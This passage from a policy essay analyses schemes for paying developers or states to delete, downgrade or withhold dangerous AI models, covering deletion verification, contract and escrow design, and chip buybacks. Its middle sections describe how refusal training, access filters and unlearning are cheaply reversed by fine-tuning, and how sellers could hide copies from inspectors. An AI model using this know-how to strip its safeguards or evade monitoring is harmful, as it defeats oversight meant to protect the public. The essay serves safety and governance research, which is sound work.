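| New chips designed for verification | Six to ten years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

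Most of these estimates come from people who are proposing or developing the methods, and they assume the work is funded. Scher and Thiergart, who made their estimates in November 2024, said that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. In 2026 the LessWrong draft still included an appeal for engineers to build some of the basic components. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around the technical methods until there is substantial progress on a long list of open problems.

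None of the estimates is for proving that a model has been deleted. Harack and colleagues say that after five years of effort, governments could verify rules about what the computers in data centres may do. That could be true without contradicting Barnett, who asks whether every copy of a file is gone.

Their optimism still matters to a purchase, because a buyer who is confident that nobody can run the model on a large scale has less reason to worry about a forgotten disk. But a contract signed before these methods are ready would have to rely mainly on inspectors, staff and penalties.

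### Monitoring from the start, or after the fact

A buyer's chance of verifying deletion depends heavily on when monitoring begins. Suppose a company agrees to monitoring before training starts. It trains the model in a guarded building with a slow external connection, keeps the weights encrypted everywhere else, and gives an auditor fingerprints of every checkpoint. If tests then show that the model is dangerous and the company sells it for deletion, the buyer has a list of every machine that has held the unencrypted weights. Workers can shred the disks and wipe or switch off the rest of the hardware while inspectors watch.

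Someone might still have copied the weights without leaving a trace, but they would have had to get past several independent checks, and the company would have risked being caught at each one. The LessWrong draft similarly argues that a single mistake can expose cheats who need to stay hidden. These checks give the buyer a reasonable basis for estimating the chance of detection, which it needs to decide how much money to hold back.

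If the company trained the model in private and approaches the buyer a year later, the buyer can wipe the machines it is shown but has no independent evidence about the previous year. The company's logs might be accurate, but someone could have edited them. Former employees may have copies, and so may thieves the company never noticed. Wiping the known machines more thoroughly would not resolve any of these uncertainties.

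Barnett says the minimum response to a dangerous model is to monitor how its developer uses its chips and watch for anyone taking the weights. He warns that even this may fail if someone took a copy before the monitoring began. For a model trained in private, the buyer would probably have to continue the monitoring until rivals had caught up.

The purchase could still reduce some risks. The company would have to stop selling access to the model, and it couldn't secretly keep serving millions of customers. That would end misuse by customers. Destroying 49 of 50 copies would also leave thieves with fewer places to steal the model from. But the purchase would give little protection against the company or its government continuing to use the model in secret.

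A government that trained its model in a military data centre is the hardest seller to check. Even if it let inspectors in, it could hide chips more easily than a company, and an employee who reported a hidden copy to a foreign buyer could go to prison.

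## Experiments on removing dangerous abilities from a model

A buyer who can't confirm that a model is gone might instead pay the company to downgrade or convert it and keep the safer version as a product. The uranium purchase worked this way, and turning the diluted fuel back into weapons uranium would have taken about a fifth as much enrichment work as starting from natural uranium. In experiments on AI models, restoring an ability that researchers had removed has usually taken less than a thousandth of the original training effort, and sometimes less than a millionth.

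Researchers measure this reversal cost by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more on chosen text, until the ability comes back. They count the text in tokens (words or pieces of words). A token costs about as much to process in fine-tuning as in the original training, so a simple ratio compares the two:

reversal ratio = tokens needed to restore the ability ÷ tokens used in the original training

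For the uranium, the equivalent is 1.1 million SWU ÷ 5.8 million SWU, or about 19 percent.

Few of these experiments involve real weapons knowledge. Many use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but that someone working on a weapon would tend to know. Others remove a model's knowledge of an ordinary subject, such as medicine, or of a whole language.

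### Refusals and access filters

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training leaves nearly all of a model's knowledge in place. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, and the model lost almost none of its general ability. Meta had used about 1.7 million GPU-hours to train the model, which would cost $3.4 million at $2 an hour. The reversal ratio, which is the cost of removing the refusals divided by the cost of training the model, was therefore below 0.006 percent.

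Access filters, such as the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, do not change a model's weights. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model, Opus 4.8. The title overstates the change, because Fable kept the abilities it shared with Mythos. The company could switch the filter off at almost no cost, so the reversal ratio is practically zero.

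### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a model's weights by training it to do badly on a set of dangerous text while still doing well on a set of harmless text. One widely tested method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards random values when the model processes the dangerous text.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a typical result for a model with 7 billion parameters. After standard unlearning, the model answered 26 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, about what guessing among four answers would give. After fine-tuning on 60 examples, it answered 63 percent correctly. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar experiment in which the model scored 64.4 percent before any unlearning.

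If each of the 60 examples had 2,000 tokens and the fine-tuning went through them three times, it would have used 360,000 tokens. Models of this size typically train on at least a trillion tokens, so the reversal ratio would be below 0.0001 percent.

Other tests gave similar results. The survey describes work by Łucki and colleagues in which ten examples restored most of the hazardous ability. They concluded that unlearning is no more robust than ordinary safety training, because both mainly hide knowledge. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compares old and new methods, none of which withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning (1,600 examples). A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model only on its own servers can cheaply apply the unlearning again afterwards, which helps a buyer who trusts the developer to do so.

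*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method closer to conversion, which keeps a model's ability in one chosen field and suppresses all its other abilities, including harmless ones. After the model was fine-tuned on 400 ordinary examples, about 40 percent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. The paper therefore recommends the method for models that nobody will train again. A company that turned its model into a scanner for hospital software would probably want to update it regularly, and those updates might accidentally restore some of the dangerous ability.

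Newer methods do better. The one proposed in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* held the WMDP score to 36 percent after the same 60 examples, though 60 examples is a very light test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes another improved method, warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety and also recommends independent audits and access controls.

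### Unlearning followed by distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. Companies already do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their products. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first put a model through unlearning, then distilled it into a new model with random starting weights. The idea is that the new model learns only from the old one's outputs, which no longer display the suppressed ability.

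The researchers trained a small, 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. In a second experiment, they removed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction. Fine-tuning restored the lost abilities much more slowly in the distilled models than in models that had only been through unlearning. In some cases, it took almost as long as teaching those abilities to a model that had never trained on the removed material.

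Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. With a higher α, the developer needs more training to repair the model, but the removed ability is harder to restore. At the strongest setting, the resulting model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60 to 80 percent as much computing. For a model that cost $500 million to train, this process would cost $300 million to $400 million.

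The method did less well when Lee and colleagues applied it to a real product, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. The model resisted seven kinds of fine-tuning attack better than after unlearning alone, but it scored 4.88 percent lower on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Some rival methods did about as well overall. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training. They report how far the abilities had returned after a set amount of fine-tuning, but not how much fine-tuning would restore them fully, so the reversal ratio can't be calculated.

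### Training from filtered data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data before training starts. In the leading experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspect documents. For one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8 or 9 percent of the total. For another, they had a small AI classifier check the flagged documents for the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering increased the computing required by less than 1 percent.

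The filtered models did far worse on the biology questions than an unfiltered one, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still hadn't fully regained the missing knowledge. The ratio is

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055 percent

This is a minimum, because the test stopped before the models recovered, and it is more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But the attack took only 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 to rent, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text to train on, since the WMDP project cost over $200,000. A company that had filtered its own data would already have the documents it removed, so it wouldn't have this trouble.

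The filtered models could also still use dangerous facts that someone supplied along with a question. A safeguard added after training reduced this problem, but none of the defences withstood two kinds of attack combined.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a page about farming could stay in the data without its sentence about food poisoning. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and were not noticeably worse in other subjects. An attacker needed 13 times as many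 tokens to restore the medical knowledge after token filtering as after unlearning.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone caught up with an unfiltered one after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning. Adding unlearning after training raised this to 0.15 million, and suppression during training raised it to 2.09 million. That is about 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone, but only 0.010 percent of the original training.

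Filtering looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where training on 305 million tokens wasn't enough to restore the ability. But the two experiments define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did, and a model can quickly get better at that by picking up the style and vocabulary. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, which depends more on particular facts. A buyer would care more about whether a model can answer questions.

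In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the unwanted material but confined what it learned from that material to a reserved set of parameters, which they then set to zero. They removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after unlearning and 85 to 92 million after filtering. If the original training used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the reversal ratio was about 1.8 percent, the highest in any of these experiments. The method slowed training by 6 percent.

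*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) lists two released biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers filtered many viruses or viral proteins out of the training data. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's worrying abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody knows how close this brought it to an unfiltered Evo 2, because no such model exists.

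### What frontier developers have reported

The large AI companies have published much less. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering cut the model's margin over random guessing by 33 percent, and it preserved the model's useful abilities. If guessing scored 25 percent and the unfiltered model 34 percent, for example, the filtered model would score 31 percent and so still have most of the measurable harmful knowledge.

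OpenAI filtered biological weapons knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, according to documentation quoted by Fortune (2025). The model still scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology. The filtering may still have worked, because OpenAI seems to have filtered the data for some of its closed models too, and an unfiltered gpt-oss-120b might have scored higher. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

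There is even less evidence for cyber abilities. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Claude Opus 4.7. The finished model was less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos, but it might have been without those efforts, and the company's statement doesn't include the cost of reversing the reduction. Anthropic has also developed GRAM, a method meant to control access to dual-use abilities more robustly than a filter does, but it hasn't tested the method at frontier scale or applied it to any Claude model.

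### The ratios beside re-enrichment

The last column below applies each ratio to a model that cost $500 million to train. These figures only illustrate scale, because nobody has measured the cost of reversal for a model that large.

| Method and experiment | Parameters | General ability lost | Reversal ratio | For a $500 million model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training (Lermen and colleagues) | 70 billion | Almost none | Below 0.006% | Below $30,000 |
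| Unlearning (*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*) | 7 billion | Not compared here | Below 0.0001%, estimated | Below $500 |
| Unlearning, then distillation (Lee and colleagues) | 2 billion | 4.88% on MMLU | Not measured | – |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | None found | Above 0.055% | Above $275,000 |
| Filtering, judged by text prediction (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | Very little | 0.0005% | $2,500 |
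| Filtering with suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | Very little | 0.010% | $50,000 |
| Confining and erasing (Shilov and colleagues) | 0.25 billion | 6% slower training | About 1.8%, estimated | $9 million |
| Diluting weapons uranium | – | – | 19% | $95 million |

The uranium ratio is about ten times the best AI figure and nearly 2,000 times the figure for filtering with suppression. Russia would also have needed enrichment plants to reverse the dilution, whereas a few rented GPUs were enough to reverse most of the changes to these models.

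Larger models may well have lower ratios. The largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained needed about five times as much fine-tuning to overcome suppression as the smallest, but its original training was nine times as large, so the ratio fell from about 0.017 percent to 0.010 percent. Rathi and Radford also found that undoing each method took a smaller share of the original training in larger models. The 1.8 percent figure comes from the smallest model in the table, so it is probably the least reliable guide to a frontier model.

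### The original model survives

A company that trains a new model on filtered data still has the original, whereas Russian workers who diluted a tonne of HEU no longer had that tonne. The same is true of distillation, which starts from the original model, and of unlearning, unless the company overwrites every copy of the old weights. With the method of Shilov and colleagues, a single training run can produce both a capable version and a safe one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes this as an advantage over filtering, because a developer could offer the capable version only to trusted users. But a buyer would have to make sure that someone destroyed the capable version.

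A seller who wants the dangerous ability back can restore it in the new model or load a hidden copy of the old one. The real cost of reversal is that of the cheaper option, and keeping a hidden copy costs almost nothing. Even if researchers found a removal method as hard to undo as diluting uranium, a dishonest seller could still load the old copy.

The measured ratios still show how much protection a buyer gets against a thief who steals the new model, or against the public if the company releases its weights. They would also matter for the seller if the developer had filtered the data before training its first version, because there would be no original model.

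### Checking that an ability has gone

The buyer would at least want to know that the new model is as safe as the seller claims. Testing its answers isn't enough, as another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows. They trained their model, which had learned English and Korean, to imitate one that had seen only English, until the two gave almost identical outputs. A buyer who compared only those outputs would have judged the two models equally safe, but when both were fine-tuned on Korean, the imitator regained the language far faster than the other model learned it.

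A better test is to hire experts to try to restore the ability, and record how much fine-tuning it takes. If they succeed, the buyer knows that restoring it takes no more fine-tuning than they used. If they fail, someone with a better technique might still succeed, as O'Brien and colleagues point out about their own results.

Someone who has only a model's weights can't tell whether a particular document contributed to them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training on different sets of data can produce practically the same weights. They concluded that an auditor has to check the process that produced the model.

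Cryptographers have proposed ways for a developer to prove that it has altered a model as promised. In a protocol by Eisenhofer and colleagues (2022), the developer publishes a fingerprint of its training data and later proves that it made the new model by an agreed procedure, from data that no longer includes the items to be removed. The ZK-APEX method described earlier also provides proof of the promised change.

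Such a proof shows only that the company followed the agreed procedure. If the contract calls for a kind of unlearning that ten examples can undo, the unlearning is nearly useless even if the company proves it carried it out. The protocols are more promising for filtered training, where the buyer wants to know what data the model was trained on. But the filter may have missed dangerous documents, and the proof wouldn't reveal them.

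### How robust is robust enough?

Researchers disagree about how far to trust these safeguards. Anthropic says government researchers found the filters on Fable extraordinarily strong, and O'Brien and colleagues think filtering data could become a useful layer of defence for open-weight models. Rathi and Radford argue that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

Much of this disagreement comes from assuming different attackers. The tests of Fable involved people who could send requests but didn't have the weights. An access filter can stop most of them but does nothing against someone who has the weights. In a purchase, the seller has the weights, the original data and the engineers who built the model, so the pessimistic results are more relevant.

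The disagreement about scale is harder to settle. Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced medical ability more in larger models, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues worry that more capable models will learn a dangerous ability from the few documents that a filter misses. A very capable model might also work out missing facts from the ones it has. Testing this on a frontier model would require training it twice, with and without the filter, which only a few companies could afford.

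### Coding and other abilities with two uses

All the methods work best on an ability that is easy to separate from the model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise scientific knowledge because a model learns it from a small share of its training documents. Filtering has worked less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text.

Even in biology, the separation between dangerous and harmless knowledge is imperfect. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was set to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. In the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained with suppression, error was higher than in an unfiltered model by 4.09 points on medical questions, 0.59 in biology and 0.16 in general subjects.

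Hacking is much harder to separate from programming. A model could learn to find security flaws from textbooks, bug reports and published fixes, and a developer that filtered all of these out would have a poor coding assistant. Lee and colleagues made cyber knowledge harder to restore in Gemma-2-2B, but they measured it with multiple-choice questions, and a model could fail those and still be good at finding flaws in real software. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

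This affects the price of a downgrade as well as its safety. Few customers pay for a model because it knows about dangerous viruses, so a company might accept little money to remove that knowledge, and OpenAI filtered some of it out without being paid. But coding is one of the main things customers pay for. In the earlier example, the company wanted $1 billion for a downgrade because it expected the safer version to earn $2 billion instead of $3 billion. If removing the hacking ability also ruined the model's programming and the safer version earned only $500 million, the company would want $2.5 billion, nearly as much as for retiring the model.

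## Designs for a purchase scheme, tested on four cases

Payment is most likely to work when the buyer can easily see whether the seller has kept its promise. A developer paid not to publish its weights can't publish them secretly, so withholding payment should be enough to enforce the deal. A government paid to delete a military model can keep a copy with little risk, and deterring that would cost an enormous amount. A contract with a private company over one unreleased model might work, but only if its employees would report a hidden copy.

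### What a buyer could pay for

Deletion is the simplest thing to ask for. But the buyer has no good way to look for a hidden copy, so the contract has to rely heavily on penalties and informants.

Under a custody agreement, the company would encrypt the weights and divide the key between itself and an outside custodian, so that neither could open the file alone. The custodian could check that the encrypted file is intact, and researchers could study the model if both sides agreed. Custody should also cost less than deletion. But it does nothing about unencrypted copies, and a government could seize both halves of the key.

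A developer could also keep using the model but promise not to publish its weights. Anyone can see whether the weights have appeared online. The developer might claim that a thief published them, so the contract should cancel the payment no matter who did. This also gives the developer a reason to guard the weights well.

Another option is to buy a converted product for several years, as American power companies bought diluted uranium. A health ministry might pay a company $500 million a year for five years to scan hospital software for flaws, on condition that the company stops using the original model. The ministry can judge whether the scans are useful, and it can cancel the remaining years if a copy of the original turns up. It should link the price to the market, because if the market price of such scans halved every year, a fixed price would be 16 times the market price by the fifth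 year.

Chips are easier to check than anything else a buyer could pay for, and the seller no longer has them after delivery. But the seller can buy more, and buying many chips outright is very expensive.

Finally, a buyer could pay the people who build dangerous models to do other work. Paying 200 researchers $5 million each would cost $1 billion a year. The buyer can see where they work but not whom they advise in private, and their old employer can hire replacements. High pay for leaving the field might also attract more people into it. The website Extinction Bounties instead proposes fines that would make these researchers' present work financially ruinous, so that they change jobs.

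### The terms of the contract

A fund could avoid encouraging developers to train dangerous models just to sell to it by buying only models that an independent tester had examined before a cut-off date, and basing the price on those test results. Government institutes already test some models before release, so they would have some of the evidence.

Developers may not believe that the fund will keep to its cut-off date. If someone trained a far more dangerous model a year later, the fund would be under great pressure to buy that one too. A law against training such models after the cut-off would make the fund's refusal more believable, at least in the country that passed it.

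The company must also agree not to train or buy an equally dangerous model for a set period. Auditors would test its new models with questions the company hadn't seen, and would check its large training runs. This agreement raises the purchase price, because the company gives up its next product as well as its current one.

Most of the price would go into escrow, where a neutral third party holds the money until the seller has met the conditions. The release date would be fixed in advance. If the money were instead released once rivals matched the model, when a hidden copy would be worth much less, the company could get paid sooner by helping a rival catch up.

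A company that breaks the contract would lose the money held in escrow, repay what it had already received and pay a penalty. It may have spent the money by then, so a bank should guarantee the repayment and the penalty. An independent arbitrator should decide whether the company has broken the contract, because a buyer that made that decision and also got its money back could profit from a false accusation. The forfeited money could go towards repairing vulnerable software instead of back to the buyer.

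Part of a purchase scheme could also reward informants. Extinction Bounties proposes a "fine-insured bounty", in which anyone who develops banned AI faces a huge fine and the first person to expose them receives all of it. Developers would have to carry insurance against the fine, so insurers would have a strong reason to audit them.

Giving informants the whole fine could tempt an employee to make a secret copy and then report it. A smaller share would still be life-changing, and the contract could refuse rewards to people who made copies on their own initiative. Insurance may also weaken the deterrent, because a dishonest company whose insurer pays the penalty loses little more than its premium. The scheme would then depend on how good the insurer's audits are. However, insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate fraud.

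Extinction Bounties suggests leaving the definition of a violation "a little fuzzy". That would be a mistake in a purchase contract, because an honest company would demand more money for the risk of breaking an unclear rule.

Several states could share the price, since each would benefit from the deletion. Suppose the deletion is worth $2 billion to each of three states and costs $3.3 billion. None would buy alone, and each would prefer that the other two pay. They could each pledge $1.1 billion on condition that all three do. No state could then benefit without paying, though one might still try to bargain its share down.

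Joint action can also delay development for longer. In a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably take a couple of years to catch up. If stopping development cost $3.3 billion in each country, paying only the American side would cost $550 million per month of delay, while paying both would cost about $275 million.

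### A company with one unreleased model

The contract below applies these terms to the company whose model can break into well-defended networks. All the numbers are invented, and several come from the earlier examples.

| Term | Amount or rule |
| --- | --- |
| What the company gives up, including a year without a replacement (K) | $3 billion |
| Total price (P) | $3.3 billion |
| Payment once inspectors have watched the destruction | $0.8 billion |
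| Escrow for 12 months, with interest going to the company (H) | $2.5 billion |
| Other losses after a breach (F) | $2.5 billion, made up of the $0.8 billion repayment and a $1.7 billion penalty |
| Value of a hidden copy that the company uses (D) | $2 billion |
| Inspections | Monthly, each with a 2 percent chance of finding a copy in use |
| Reward for an informant | $500 million |

The first condition is a price of at least K. An honest company also has to consider the risk that the arbitrator wrongly finds a breach. If that risk is 5 percent, the company loses $250 million on average, which leaves $3.05 billion, just enough for it to sign.

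The second condition is that D is no more than p × (F + H), where p is the chance of detection. Suppose ten engineers would have to know about the copy for the company to use it, and with the reward each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is then 65 percent. Adding the inspections raises p to about 73 percent.

A company that cheats stands to lose $5 billion, so its expected loss is about $3.6 billion. An honest company might also lose the money through a false accusation, which reduces the deterrent to about $3.5 billion. The copy is worth only $2 billion, so an honest company does better than a cheat. With these figures, the contract would stop deterring cheats if p fell below about 42 percent.

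A copy that the company only stores is harder to deter. If two people know about it and inspectors have no chance of finding it, p is 19 percent and the expected loss is about $0.9 billion. The contract deters the company from keeping the copy only if the copy is worth less than that. It probably would be, since the company couldn't build a product from it without telling more people. But the company could wait until the escrow ended, so the repayment and penalty should apply for several years afterward.

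The buyer can't tell from the contract whether the company would have dropped the model anyway, as OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Sales plans and board minutes from before the fund opened would help the buyer judge this. Custody could reduce wasted spending by letting the buyer pay for a year at a time and stop once rivals had released similar models.

### A developer about to publish its weights

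A developer that gives its model away earns little from downloads, but it may gain customers, recruits and influence. Suppose publishing now rather than in a year is worth $200 million to the developer. The buyer puts $250 million in escrow for a year, and the developer gets nothing if the weights appear online during that time.

An honest developer with a 5 percent chance of having the file stolen would receive about $238 million on average, so it should accept. A developer that published the file early would gain $200 million but lose $250 million, unless it disguised the file so well that nobody recognised it. The buyer doesn't need the power to fine anyone, so it could make this deal with a foreign developer.

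The promise would also give defenders a year to use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers could download it. The developer could still misuse the model or secretly share it with its government, but the buyer would have prevented a public release, which is the hardest of these events to reverse.

The main weakness is that other developers may publish similar models. If three developers had equivalent models, the buyer would have to pay $750 million in total, and a fourth developer could still make the purchase useless by publishing its own. The contract should therefore end early if a comparable model appears, and the buyer should pay the developer for the months it waited.

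Developers might also announce a publication date just to attract an offer. The buyer can look for signs that the plan is genuine, such as earlier open releases and preparation for this one, but developers who show these signs are also the most able to demand payment again for their next model.

### A state programme

Suppose a hidden copy of a military model is worth $10 billion to the government that owns it, and foreign inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding it. Hiding the copy is then worthwhile unless the government would lose at least $200 billion if caught. A buyer is unlikely to put that much in escrow, and no court could make the government pay a fine that large.

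Ongoing benefits could serve the same purpose, because the government would lose the rest of them if others caught it cheating. Benefits worth $20 billion a year for ten years would put $200 billion at risk at the start, if future money counts the same as money now. The amount at risk would shrink each year, unless both sides expected to renew the deal.

Under existing proposals for AI treaties, states would receive this kind of benefit rather than a purchase price. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions where these incentives aren't enough. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI development under mutual inspection. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in his post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that other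 countries follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future wealth.

The shares could be very large. In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a summary of the plan, people outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 each in 2032, compared with $45,000 for each American adult. At that average, a country of 50 million people would receive $60 billion that year. But the plan assumes that the economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032. A government that doubts this forecast has little reason to give up a weapon for a share of the proceeds.

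China's decision matters most. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would agree because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in electric cars, batteries, industrial robots and much else, so its leaders may not think they need a deal. A Plan A co-author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The price a government asks depends on how it expects the race to end, and it may keep those expectations secret.

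Governments have already traded access to chips for other concessions. In 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the United States agreed to grant export licences to the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD in return for looser Chinese controls on rare-earth magnets. In December it decided to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese companies in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue. FDD (2025), an American research institute, noted reports that China would limit purchases of some approved chips. Access to chips is a poor incentive for a government that is trying to do without them. Chips would also be an awkward reward for deleting a model, since the recipient could use them to run a hidden copy.

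*AI 2040* includes an arrangement closer to a deposit, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize or destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory. This raises F in the second condition for a state that no court can fine.

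But a deposit works only if both sides know when they would lose it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before the destruction starts. A government that depended less on AI chips than its rival might also destroy both sides' data centres to gain an advantage. The plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation. According to Hamamoto, they put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent.

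### Weights that are already public

Once a model's weights are public, buying copies achieves nothing. If 10,000 people have downloaded the file and a fund pays 9,999 of them to delete it, the remaining person can put it back online. The fund might also increase the number of copies. If it offered $1,000 for each deletion, anyone could download the file onto a disk costing less than $100 and ask for payment.

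A buyer could pay websites to take the file down, which would stop some casual users but not a determined attacker. It could also pay the developer not to publish the next version, using the escrow contract described above. For the existing model, the money would do more good if spent on repairing software or screening DNA orders.

### Buying the chips

MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to house any group of connected chips in a monitored site if it is more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website put the cost of 16 H100s at around $500,000 in mid-2025, or about $31,000 each. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely. The notes don't mention paying the owners.

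The limit of 16 is meant to stop large training runs. The treaty would ban any run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for runs above 10²². According to an estimate in the notes, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

Running an existing model is much easier. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 have 1,280 gigabytes, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. Someone could therefore run one of the largest public models, or a stolen model of that size, without breaking the rule. To prevent this, a buyer would have to include much smaller clusters, but according to the notes, finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult.

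Buying every large cluster would be very expensive. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, and worldwide spending on data centres to reach almost $1 trillion. Buying one year's construction worldwide would therefore cost about 300 times as much as the $3.3 billion contract. Owners could also spend the money on new chips unless governments limited chip production.

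Paying for monitoring would be far cheaper. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports the plan's estimate that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If $1 trillion a year is spent on construction, that adds $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and governments could pay all of it without buying any chips.

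They could also compensate the owners of small clusters, who would keep their chips. A university with 100 H100s has about $3.1 million worth of chips. If moving them and losing some working time costs it 10 percent of their value, $310,000 would cover the loss. Compensating ten thousand such owners would cost $3.1 billion, about as much as the example model. The payment would give owners less reason to resist or hide, and it could fall every week to encourage them to declare their chips early.

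*AI 2040* uses payment mainly for chips that nobody can trace. In Hamamoto's account, large owners first declare what they have, and investigators then account for smaller holdings. About 1 percent of the computing power sold remains missing. Half of that is later found in data centres spotted by satellite, and the two governments offer cash and legal amnesty for the rest.

Hamamoto's figures allow a rough estimate of the price. A holding of 2,800 H100-equivalents is 0.001 percent of the world's computing power in the scenario, and is worth roughly $18 million. The missing 0.5 percent would then be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, worth $9 billion. A government could offer double the market price and spend $18 billion, a small sum compared with the cost of buying all the chips. The offer might well persuade smugglers and forgetful owners to sell. It wouldn't persuade a state that was using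 its chips for a secret project, but any chips still missing after the purchases would deserve more suspicion.

According to public allegations compiled by Epoch AI, chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s had gone missing or been diverted to China by the end of 2025. That equals a quarter of the computing power Epoch estimates China had obtained through legal imports and domestic production, and Epoch considers the true amount of smuggling almost certainly higher. Buying 300,000 H100s at $31,000 each would cost about $9 billion. A fund offering that price would have to exclude chips made after a cut-off date, or people would smuggle more to sell to it.

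The danger from the missing chips depends on how they are used. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of existing chips would need more than a decade to develop AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. But a hidden copy of an already dangerous model could run immediately on a handful of those chips.

Governments could mostly ignore phones and home computers. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on chips in scattered locations has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers.

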